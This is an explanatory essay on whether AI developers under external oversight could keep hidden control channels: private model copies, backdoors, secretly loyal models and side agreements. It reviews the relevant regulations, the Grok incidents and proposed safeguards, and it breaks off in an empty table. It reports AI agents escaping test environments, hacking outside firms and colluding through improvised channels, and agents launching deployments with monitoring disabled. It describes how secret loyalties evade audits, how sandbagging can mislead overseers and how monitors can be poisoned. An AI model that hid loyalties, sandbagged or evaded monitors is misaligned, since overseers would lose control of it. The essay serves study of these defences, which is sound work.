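# Whether AI developers that accept external oversight can keep undisclosed control channels beneath it

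## Control channels and the oversight that developers have accepted

External oversight of an AI developer means that people the developer does not command, such as evaluators, regulators or business partners, examine its systems or share control of them. Suppose an evaluator tests a new model for a month, finds its safeguards sound and approves it for release, but an executive at the company can still use a copy from before the safeguards were added. The approval is accurate for the model the evaluator tested. But the executive can give the other copy requests that the released model would refuse, on a server that keeps no logs of them.

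The case is invented, but the conditions it requires are fairly ordinary. A developer ends up with many versions of each model, and its staff use some of them in-house. Using a model inside the company that made it is called *internal deployment*, whether or not the company ever releases the model.

The executive's copy is an *undisclosed control channel*, a way of directing, changing or using a system that its overseers do not know about but would want to. Every developer has engineers who can retrain a model or rewrite its instructions, but that power alone is not an undisclosed channel, because any competent overseer expects it. A channel can be undisclosed to one overseer but not to another. For example, a company's board might know about the executive's copy while a regulator does not.

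### Where a channel can lie

A control channel can be a disposition that someone trained into the model itself. It may be a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, or a *secret loyalty*, a disposition to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure. Every copy of the model has the disposition, whether or not the person running it knows.

The channel can also be outside the model, in the systems through which people use it. Examples include the executive's undeclared version, access that leaves no log, and hidden instructions, which the company feeds to the model ahead of a user's request and the user never sees. An evaluator could study the approved model for a year without discovering any of these, because they are not part of it.

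A control channel can also exist above the model, in private agreements and decision rights. An investor might hold a side letter that gives it a say in how the company uses its strongest system, or a founder might have an understanding with the directors that the safety committee's refusals do not bind him. Software tests would not reveal these arrangements. Any evidence would be in contracts and in what people remember agreeing to.

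An overseer's chances of finding an undisclosed control channel depend a good deal on what it can examine. Testing models, inspecting servers and reading contracts are different jobs, and few overseers have the staff or the authority for all of them.

### What a hidden channel is not

Overseers often work under restrictions that they know about. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, a developer could forbid its auditors to take notes or copy files, and could let them read materials only on its premises. Those restrictions might make for a bad audit, but the auditors would know about them. Embedded evaluators, the outside assessors who work inside a company for weeks or months, also know the terms that developers give them.

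Some unlogged routes into a system are accidents rather than control channels. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) recounts that a contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. Nobody had opened that route on purpose or was using it to direct anything. A gap like this becomes a control channel when someone notices it, keeps quiet and starts to use it. The two look much alike from outside, so an overseer who finds an unlogged route does not yet know whether it is an accident or a control channel.

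Undisclosed control of an AI system is most easily confused with the system acting against its own developer. Also in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's change of corporate structure, reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an improvised channel, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. This was a hidden channel of a sort, but it differs from the executive's case, in which the model does exactly as it is told, because OpenAI itself did not know what the channel was for and no person was at the other end of it.

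The difference matters because much of the present oversight took shape after incidents like these and is aimed at models that disobey their makers. Such models also tend to leave a victim, who may raise the alarm. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows of the hacks only because the companies chose to disclose them. That holds for the hacks by Anthropic's models but less so for those by OpenAI's, because according to Not For Private Gain, Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI realised that its own models were behind it. An executive who quietly uses a private copy of a model may well leave no victim to report it.

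### What overseers may demand and what they take on trust

The broadest commitment that American developers have made is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 together with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, Greg Brockman. It runs to two pages and sets out four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine lists in order:

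- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes what is wrong
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them

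The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories said it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, according to the Indian news agency IANS, but that had not happened by 4 December, when the Associated Press published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Business Standard notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. As far as the published accounts show, there is no minimum level of access either, so an auditor can demand only what its arrangement with the company provides for.

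The audit has a further weakness that better access would only partly fix. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether the company's controls are working as intended, but the executive's copy is outside those controls. The auditor could therefore truthfully report to the board committee that all the controls are working perfectly, even though the copy exists.

The European Commission has much stronger formal powers. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable kind behind chatbots and agents, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against the companies that provide them. It can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The official text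 on the European Commission's *Article 92* page allows an evaluation if the documents a company has supplied are not enough to judge whether it complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, covers how deep an evaluation may go. The Commission may ask for *black-box access*, which shows an evaluator only a model's inputs and outputs, much as a customer sees them, or *white-box access*, which extends to the model's internal parameters (its weights) and often to the training data and records. The access it may request includes an ordinary programming interface, source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also ask to inspect and modify the state of the system while the model runs,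 and to have every level of access that the company's own employees have. It may require the company to switch off logging of what the inspectors do, to the extent that the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it.

These strong powers would reach many channels in and around the model, but they attach to a particular model. The Commission has to know, or at least suspect, that a version exists before it can ask for it, although inspectors with access to the hosting infrastructure might come across others. "Every level of access that employees have" also depends on the company's account of who has what access. Private agreements are even harder to reach. Under the European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), the Commission may ask for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. That would cover a side letter that bore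 on compliance, but only if someone thought to ask for it. The Commission can reopen a case it closed on incomplete or misleading information, but only if it discovers the problem.

None of this has been used much yet. The Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the summer's hacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, reported that it planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported a legal dispute about how far the Act applies to such incidents. The Act exempts some research activities, but Bloomberg's unnamed sources think that the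 hacks could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If they are wrong, the exemption would matter a great deal here, because a company could easily describe an undeclared in-house version as research. The AI Office may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisory staff for these models by 2030.

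Boards are closer to a developer's operations than any regulator, and in principle they can see the channels that control its models. OpenAI has the most developed example of this kind of oversight. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a role for the Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit parent. The committee oversees safety practices in the business and can require it to halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up other releases.

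Not For Private Gain, writing in September 2026, doubts that the committee can do much more than that. Its members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to oversight. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the business that the nonprofit oversees. The agreements required a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, and after ten months OpenAI had not named one. OpenAI also has not published the contract language that defines "safety and security" decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how far the committee's approval right extends. This is not in itself a hidden channel, since the committee presumably knows its own powers. The campaign could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the escapes that came before the Hugging Face attack. A part-time committee can stop a release that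 it knows about, but for nearly everything else it depends on the managers it is supposed to check.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026, would make outside verification part of American law. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that even the federal government's access to models before release is currently voluntary, under a June executive order. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an independent auditor every year. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also have to retain a licensed *independent verification organisation*, which would report at least every six months. This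 organisation could demand unredacted records, access to staff and systems, and anything else it reasonably needs. Its work would cover internal deployment as well as released models. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use in response to an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

This would be the first of the four arrangements to put a licensed outsider inside the largest American developers with a legal right to look at internal use. The verifier must describe in its report any material restriction on what it could see, but it can only describe the restrictions it knows of. Its lead assessor must also certify that the report omits nothing material, and it is not obvious how anyone could certify that about a company's undeclared systems. The difficulty is *completeness*, which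 means that a declaration leaves out nothing relevant and is distinct from everything in it being true.

The bill's definitions also fit the executive's case badly. Developers must report "unauthorized access" to a model's weights, but it is doubtful whether this includes access by the person who gives the authorisation. For channels above the model, a privately held developer would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but this requirement covers only shares and does not cover side agreements.

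The bill may change considerably before a vote. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Instead, on 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised version that would widen verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the bill has not passed when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Some states have already acted, including Illinois, which will require annual independent audits from 2028.

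Observers hold roughly three views of these arrangements. Some think a developer can accept all of them and still keep a hidden channel, because each overseer examines only what it knows to ask for. Others think such a channel would be hard to keep for long, because the people who build and run it would have to stay silent and it tends to leave traces in the company's records. A third group thinks the worry is misplaced, because most of what overseers miss is what they have openly agreed not to examine.

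## The case that accepting oversight does not rule out hidden control

The worry that a developer could accept oversight and still keep a hidden channel comes mainly from research on how a small group might use AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set it out most fully in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute for AI strategy. They recommend a good deal of oversight and believe that countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early. But they fear that auditors will have weaker AI and less access than the company under audit, and so could approve a model that secretly serves one of the company's executives.

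A reader who finds coups far-fetched can still take the argument seriously, because its middle steps are about what happens inside an AI company and would apply equally to an executive with much smaller ambitions.

### Power without other people's cooperation

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to enforce orders, civil servants to carry them out and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people may refuse. Davidson and his co-authors think AI could remove this check, because a leader could replace soldiers, officials and workers with systems that obey one person. They call such systems *singularly loyal*.

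A similar check exists inside an AI company. An executive who wanted something improper done to a model would ordinarily have to ask engineers, who might refuse, resign or call a journalist. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers also want ethical limits, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The finished system will therefore do things that are unethical but legal, which might include building a hidden loyalty into the next model, even though nobody in the scenario trained it with that in mind.

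This matters for outside oversight, which relies on insiders more than the legal texts suggest. The verification organisation in the FRONTIER Act, for example, could demand access to a developer's staff, but that power is much less useful if none of the staff took part in the work.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked whether any arms manufacturer had ever tried to overthrow a government, since they already make weapons that could do it. Davidson did not know of a case. He thought this was partly because weapons need soldiers, who are committed to the rule of law, and partly because several competing suppliers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a market with only one to three leading AI companies would make conspiracy easier or unnecessary. Davidson still called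 a company-led coup the more speculative kind because it has so little historical precedent.

### Why an insider would need secrecy

A head of state can argue publicly that military AI should be loyal to the commander-in-chief, as soldiers are, and he might win the argument. A company executive has no such claim to the obedience of an army or a ministry, so any loyalty to him in the systems they buy would have to be secret.

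Davidson and his co-authors think secret loyalty could reach a government or an army through several generations of models. An executive starts with an AI workforce inside the company that obeys him openly. He tells it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to its successors until one is deployed in a government or an army. Even if the buyer tests that model very carefully, the decisive step happened several generations earlier, in systems that the company may have used only in-house.

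Their longest illustration is set in 2030, when a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them embed a hidden loyalty in everything the project makes. Outside organisations test the products rigorously but find nothing, because the project's AI is far better than theirs. But the story assumes much of what is in dispute, namely that one project can get so far ahead that nobody can check its work.

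### How exclusive access helps to hide a loyalty

Reeves's lead over the testers is an example of *exclusive access*, in which a few people can use much stronger AI than everyone else. Davidson and his co-authors expect access to narrow both across companies and within them. Rising costs and the head start from using AI to do AI research could leave only a few companies at the frontier. Within those companies, the most dangerous capabilities might be off limits even to most employees, while a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use in the name of productivity or legal caution.

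Exclusive access to more capable AI makes a secret loyalty easier to hide because the AI can do the work of creating it, so no employees need to know. It also means the auditor has to search for the loyalty with weaker AI than the company could use to hide it, perhaps without white-box access.

A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities, so that overseers underestimated it while the person it served had full use of it. A regulator would then be wrong about both how capable the company's AI was and whom it served.

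The three authors concede that none of this is certain, because detection methods will improve as well. Their argument holds only if the company stays ahead of its auditors, which depends on how much access the auditors get and what AI they can use.

### What counts as a secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) is entirely about secret loyalty and defines it more narrowly. Under its definition, someone must have created the loyalty on purpose, without telling the people who operate, audit or use the model. The principal, meaning the party the model is loyal to, could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party. "Loyalty" here means only that the model's outputs or actions favour the principal, and implies nothing about feelings.

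The definition excludes a model that picks up its own aims during training, because nobody intended those aims and they serve no principal. It also excludes open loyalties, such as a published specification that requires a model to favour its maker. Kwon and colleagues think that objections from customers, journalists and legislators might be enough to deal with open loyalties. They want technical defences against loyalties designed to escape notice, because such public pressure can do little about them.

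Secret loyalties differ in how broadly they activate and how broadly they act, two dimensions that Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. At one extreme, a loyalty activates only on a narrow trigger that its creator chose, and at the other the model continually assesses whether the moment is right. Its action may likewise be one that the creator fixed in advance or one that the model selects by its own judgement. Suppose, for a harmless example, that an olive oil producer has secretly arranged for a cooking assistant to favour its brand:

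| | The action is fixed in advance | The model selects the action |
|---|---|---|
| **One narrow trigger** | When a user asks for a salad dressing, the assistant names the brand. | When a user plans a wedding meal, the assistant does whatever will sell the most oil, such as proposing a Greek menu or advising against butter. |
| **Any suitable moment** | Whenever a user seems likely to buy oil, whatever the conversation is about, the assistant adds the same sentence of praise for the brand. | In every conversation the assistant works out what would help the brand most, which is often to leave it unmentioned. |

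The loyalty triggered by questions about salad dressing is a backdoor, and an auditor who never asks about salad dressing will miss it. But this kind of loyalty is not much use for a complicated plan, because the producer has to decide everything beforehand. A loyalty with a broad range of triggers and actions would be far more useful to its principal. It would also create many more chances for detection, although any single instance might look like ordinary advice.

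Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and that black-box audits fail to detect them. The loyalties researchers have built so far are narrow, while the coup argument depends on broad ones. It is still an open question whether present methods could produce those.

### What happened with Grok

The closest thing to evidence from a publicly used system comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Early on 14 May 2025, it began answering users of the social network X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, or standing instructions. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political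 topic.

The statement also said that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI restored the earlier prompt, promised further checks and began to publish its prompts. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reported that the company did not disclose who was responsible or how they had done it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that xAI also did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February.

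If xAI's account is right, somebody deliberately used an undisclosed control channel in a leading company's public chatbot, and the company's own review did not stop them. This was not the kind of secret loyalty that worries Kwon and colleagues, because the instruction was outside the model and went away when xAI restored the old prompt. There is also no public evidence of a principal. The person might have acted for someone else, out of conviction or as a prank. Users noticed quickly because the replies were so out of place, so the incident is a poor guide to how soon they would notice a subtler change.

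Two months later xAI released a new model, Grok 4, and users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. This surprised some experts, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". The Decoder (2025) reported similar behaviour on abortion and immigration.

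Willison doubted that anyone had planned this. Grok readily repeated its system prompt when he asked, and the prompt did not mention Musk. It included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. The behaviour was also inconsistent. Another user asked the same question and saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and then answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, he got a long comparison of both sides. He guessed that Grok turned to Musk when asked for its opinion because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI.

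xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. The model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, the company wrote, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. Among the changes that Willison recorded that day was a new instruction that answers must come from Grok's independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI also said that consulting Musk's views was not the policy it wanted and that a fix to the model itself was on its way.

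The evidence fits an accident better than a plan. Grok displayed its searches to the user, which would be strange if the behaviour were meant to be secret, and xAI's explanation accounts for the effect of the wording. But a published prompt reveals only what a company tells its model, and outsiders could not inspect the training that made Grok defer to its owner. Kwon and colleagues cite the case to illustrate that a widely used model can favour a particular person's views without any announcement, though it cannot show that anyone intended this.

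A political slant is even weaker evidence of intent. In an October 2026 study, Tapan Parikh of Cornell University and the research studio Convovo asked two models to name a candidate in each of nearly 500 American election races. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface and forced the model to choose, whereas ChatGPT declines such questions.

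Parikh then repeated 30 of the races without internet search. Grok made no choice in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three, so its Republican lean seems to have come largely from what it searched for and which sources it found. GPT-6.1 Sol still picked the Democrat in 24 of the 30. Neither result is a sign that anyone gave the models a secret loyalty to a party, since a slant can come from training data or search results without anyone choosing it.

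Every request to Grok in the study carried about 1,240 extra tokens, or small units of text, that the researchers could neither see nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. The extra text may be mundane, such as directions for using the search tool. xAI did not comment in time for the original report. But more than a year after the company began publishing its prompts, people studying the model's politics still could not read everything that went into it.

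### How much of the argument already holds

In April 2025 Davidson and his co-authors wrote that all their risk factors depended on AI much more advanced than what then existed. AI has since come considerably closer to the level needed to replace people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the companies' own published figures. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. By August 2026 it also led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1% in February.

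Human review has not kept up with AI activity. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most about one transcript in a million. These researchers worry about AI agents with their own aims, but an agent following an executive's secret instructions would attract just as little human attention. People still set the general direction of research and decide whether to release a model, but the companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 AI will become able to develop its own successors without human involvement.

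Secret loyalty is further from being demonstrated. Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) sets three conditions for a secret loyalty to be catastrophic. First, training must produce the loyalty the principal wanted rather than a broader trait that would give it away. Banerjee thinks developers can already do this or nearly can, because two experiments that deliberately trained loyalties found no spillover into other behaviour. Second, the model must be able to do serious harm, which Banerjee expects once AI can automate AI research and pass a loyalty on to its successors. Third, the model must hide the loyalty from its developer and other overseers. Banerjee is least sure about this condition.

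The doubt about concealment matters because the argument mostly fails if a loyalty cannot be kept hidden. Davidson himself said in the AXRP interview that it would be very hard to get away with a well-hidden loyalty in the models of the time, because their behaviour was too haphazard. He added that companies keep records of their training data, which someone might later search. The experiments Banerjee relies on do not remove the doubt, since success with a narrow loyalty is poor evidence that a broad one would stay hidden in a model that millions of people use.

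Exclusive access exists today in a weaker form than the argument requires. Companies use new models in-house before releasing them, and Forethought notes that employees can use "helpful-only" versions with few safety restrictions. But an executive has little advantage over the company's researchers if they have the same access. There is no public evidence that any chief executive has a far stronger model that the company's researchers cannot use.

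Filan raised a different objection with Davidson, about motive. An executive who built a model that could deceive every auditor would have reason to fear that it was deceiving him too. Even a 5% chance of that should put off someone with a comfortable life and a lot to lose. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have much better tests than the auditors, and a model that has learned to pass the auditors' tests might not pass others it has never seen. He also doubted that adding a loyalty would make a model much more dangerous if the company was already willing to release it. But he accepted that someone planning a coup would want to spread the model faster than usual, and that fear of losing control of it might deter them.

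That fear would do much less to restrain an executive with modest aims. A private copy like the one in the opening example would be enough for him, and it requires no secret loyalty, superhuman AI or replacement of the workforce. The nearest real example is the May 2025 episode, in which someone appears to have got past a leading company's internal checks just by changing a prompt. The case for hidden control is therefore stronger for channels around a model than for loyalties inside it, although most theoretical work has focused on the loyalties.

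No public evidence establishes that anyone has deliberately put a secret loyalty into a frontier model. This is mildly reassuring, because early attempts would probably be clumsy, and clumsy attempts tend to be discovered. But a secret loyalty that worked as intended would also be absent from the public record.

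## The case that hidden control is hard to keep

The lack of public cases may also simply be because hidden channels are hard to create and harder to keep. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Dave Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than *misalignment*, in which a model picks up unwanted aims during training without anyone intending it. He does not think the defence is easy, though, and he is not confident that AI companies have the monitoring it would require. Kwon and colleagues also call the threat addressable, because a loyalty to a particular person or body gives defenders something specific to look for.

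### Someone has to make the change

A secret loyalty needs somebody to tamper with the training data, the training code, the model's weights or its instructions, whereas misalignment can arise even if everyone at a company does their job properly. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that defenders control access to all of these. They can restrict who makes changes and keep records so that a change leaves traces in the logs, the data or the code history. The essay cites a research exercise in which auditors identified a model's hidden goal after they found the training data that had implanted it.

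The same reasoning applies to some channels outside the model. For example, xAI's review process failed to stop the change to Grok's system prompt, but the company could still find and reverse it.

Banerjee also expects that training a sophisticated loyalty will be too hard for one researcher, who would have to direct an AI agent to do most of the work. The request would have to be close to ordinary language and specific enough for the agent to act on. A company could therefore concentrate on checking its staff's requests to their agents, which should stay readable even if the agents' own work becomes too complicated for people to follow.

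This argument is clever, but a suspicious request can have an innocent explanation, since safety researchers build secretly loyal models to study them. In an earlier post, *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee suggests limiting such research to particular employees and reviewing what they do. The argument also wouldn't help against the executive with a private copy of a model, because he doesn't need an agent to build anything for him.

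### A loyalty has a beneficiary

Banerjee thinks the list of people who might plausibly control a model in secret is short, whereas nobody can list all the aims a misaligned model might have. He counts about 25 people who deserve high priority, among them senior officials in the United States, allied countries and adversarial states, and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every technical insider with access to training would bring the total to between 500 and 2,000. Auditors could check whether a model treats any of these people differently from comparable strangers. They might also pose as someone suspected of controlling the model, because a model that takes secret instructions from someone needs a way to recognise that person.

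Unlike a training process, a principal can also be punished. If the company caught a researcher, he would probably lose his job and any chance of working at another frontier developer, and he might be prosecuted. If the risk of discovery is high enough, most people will not try. Banerjee accepts that deterrence works less well against foreign governments, which are hard to prosecute or remove from a network.

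The short list is less helpful than it sounds. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a particular politician when a secret condition was met. According to Forethought, direct questioning never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its broad structure.

A positive finding could also be hard to interpret. A model may favour its maker's chief executive by accident, as Grok seems to have done. According to the essay on secret loyalties, the more prominent a person is in the training data, the less incriminating such a loyalty would be. This is a problem for auditors because the executives near the top of Banerjee's list tend to be famous.

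Banerjee also suggests having models from several companies check one another's work. A single principal is unlikely to have compromised all of them, so the others should disagree with any model that was compromised. This would help little if one company moved far ahead of its rivals, which he thinks is more likely than not.

### Retraining and new models

Suppose a company trains a model for a year and someone inserts a loyalty in the ninth month. Ordinary training in the last three months might remove it. To last, the loyalty would have to resist further changes, which is an extra thing to get right. Banerjee thinks a loyalty would have the best chance if someone inserted it at the end of training, but companies continue to update their models after release, so training has no dependable end.

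New models create the same difficulty on a larger scale. Until AI can pass a loyalty on to its successors, a person has to insert it again in each new model. If each attempt had an independent one-in-five chance of being discovered, someone who did this for five models would have about a two-in-three chance of being caught. The true figures are unknown, and the attempts would not be independent, because a company that missed the first might miss the others for the same reason.

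Some evidence counts against the argument from retraining. Forethought cites a 2024 experiment in which hidden behaviours survived safety training. The experiment tested simple backdoors, and a broad loyalty might be more or less fragile. Retraining does not threaten channels outside the model in the same way. A private copy goes out of date and its owner must get a newer one, but a side letter can stay in force however many times the model is replaced.

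### The proposed safeguards

Most of the safeguards are fairly standard security practice. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend requiring several people to approve any change to a training dataset and the release of any model into regular use. A record would list who approved the model, what tests they ran and how they expected it to behave. Someone who wanted to introduce a modified model would then have to explain it to colleagues, who might object. The rule would achieve much less if the approvers all worked for the person seeking approval.

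Tamper-evident records are records that nobody can alter without leaving a sign. A simple kind uses a *hash*, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anything in the file does. A company can store the hash of the weights it approved and regularly compare it with the hash of the model answering users, which would expose a swap. This does not work during training, because the weights change constantly. The company could save the full state of the model at every step, but that would take an enormous amount of storage. Banerjee and Aarne regard the problem as unsolved.

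They also want companies to record where training data came from and every change made to it. Inspecting the data is not enough; in one experiment they cite, a language model that had been told exactly how a set of poisoned data worked still could not pick it out. A record of origin does not require anyone to recognise the poison. If the finished model later behaved suspiciously, investigators could trace the data back to whoever had added it.

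Anthropic has published the most detailed account of its progress on measures like these. Its *Previous goals* (2026) raises the concern that sophisticated attackers might modify the company's models after training. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that by October the company had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic had also begun to sign all text passing between its internal systems and its models, which has so far exposed one harmless glitch. It aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

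Anthropic also no longer routinely runs an extra review of samples of the data and rewards from the later stages of training. The review had found nothing that existing processes missed, so dropping it is a reasonable use of resources if those processes are good. But it looked for conflicts with Claude's published principles that Claude itself could detect, so it would probably have missed the kind of data that the language model failed to catch in the experiment.

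Kwon and colleagues want access rules to apply to everyone, including executives. An executive who asked for unusual access would need the same approvals as an engineer, and the request would be on record. Exceptions are common in practice. At Anthropic, a single officer can allow temporary internal use of a new model before its alignment audit is complete, and the company says this officer usually will. This leaves a good deal to one person's judgement, but it is not a hidden channel, because Anthropic discloses the exception and promises to examine each such decision in its risk reports.

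The monitors need protection too, because many of them are AI models that someone could tamper with. Forethought cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter. The filter's performance fell so little that ordinary testing might not reveal the backdoor. Kwon and colleagues therefore recommend that monitoring and evaluation tools come from a different source than the systems they check. Someone who had compromised the company's own monitor would then also face one they did not control, and a disagreement between the two would be a reason to investigate.

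All this slows people down, and Banerjee and Aarne expect the cost in productivity to discourage companies from adopting much of it voluntarily.

### Who the defender is

These arguments mostly assume that the developer wants to find the channel. If the developer's leaders are keeping the channel themselves, they also control the logs, the permissions and the staff who review them. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that senior leaders can often override security controls and influence internal reviews, and they compare the danger to the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron. Banerjee worries most about company leaders and state actors, and several of the defensive advantages he describes are weakest against company leaders.

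A chief executive could exempt his own conversations with AI agents from monitoring. The threat of dismissal would do little to deter him unless the board was willing to carry it out. Banerjee also suggests that defenders could try the known ways of inserting a hidden loyalty into a model and learn what traces each one leaves. But this works only if the defenders have as much skill and computing power as the person hiding the loyalty, and outside auditors seldom do.

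Even without the company's cooperation, outsiders can still test a released model for loyalty to the company's leaders or compare it with a rival's model. Neither test would find a private copy of the model or a side letter.

The usual reply is that leaders still depend on their staff, probably even to switch off a log. Banerjee argues in his earlier post that a secret loyalty would be too risky while AI has automated only part of AI research, because there would still be too many people who might report it. Wide access to information strengthens this check. For instance, Anthropic gives all full-time employees the unredacted version of its safety roadmap, so they know which controls the company is supposed to have and could notice if one were missing.

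This reply is persuasive for a large scheme that runs through several generations of models, but much less so for a private copy, which might need help from only one engineer who accepts a plausible explanation.

AI labour weakens the reply further. Pistillo and colleagues collect figures showing that OpenAI's research organisation now uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour, and that about 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. They also report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Those agents were not carrying out an executive's secret plan, but the episode suggests that a leader may soon be able to have an unmonitored deployment launched without asking an engineer.

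The people who still decide whether to release a model are mainly chief executives, chief scientists and other senior staff, so their involvement is less reassuring than it first appears. If companies continue to automate from the bottom up, these senior staff will be the last humans involved, and they are the people this objection is about.

AI workers might refuse improper orders, as human engineers sometimes do. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which tells the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." If the training works, this would restore some of the protection that human staff used to provide. But a leader could instead give the order to a helpful-only version, which is trained to follow instructions without such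 refusals. An overseer would therefore want to know who can use these versions and whether anyone outside the leadership sees the logs.

### What changes when an outsider holds the records

An outside body could receive the records as the company's systems produce them and keep copies that the company cannot edit. This would make some of the safeguards useful even against the leadership:

| Safeguard | If the leadership controls it | If an outsider holds the records |
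|---|---|---|
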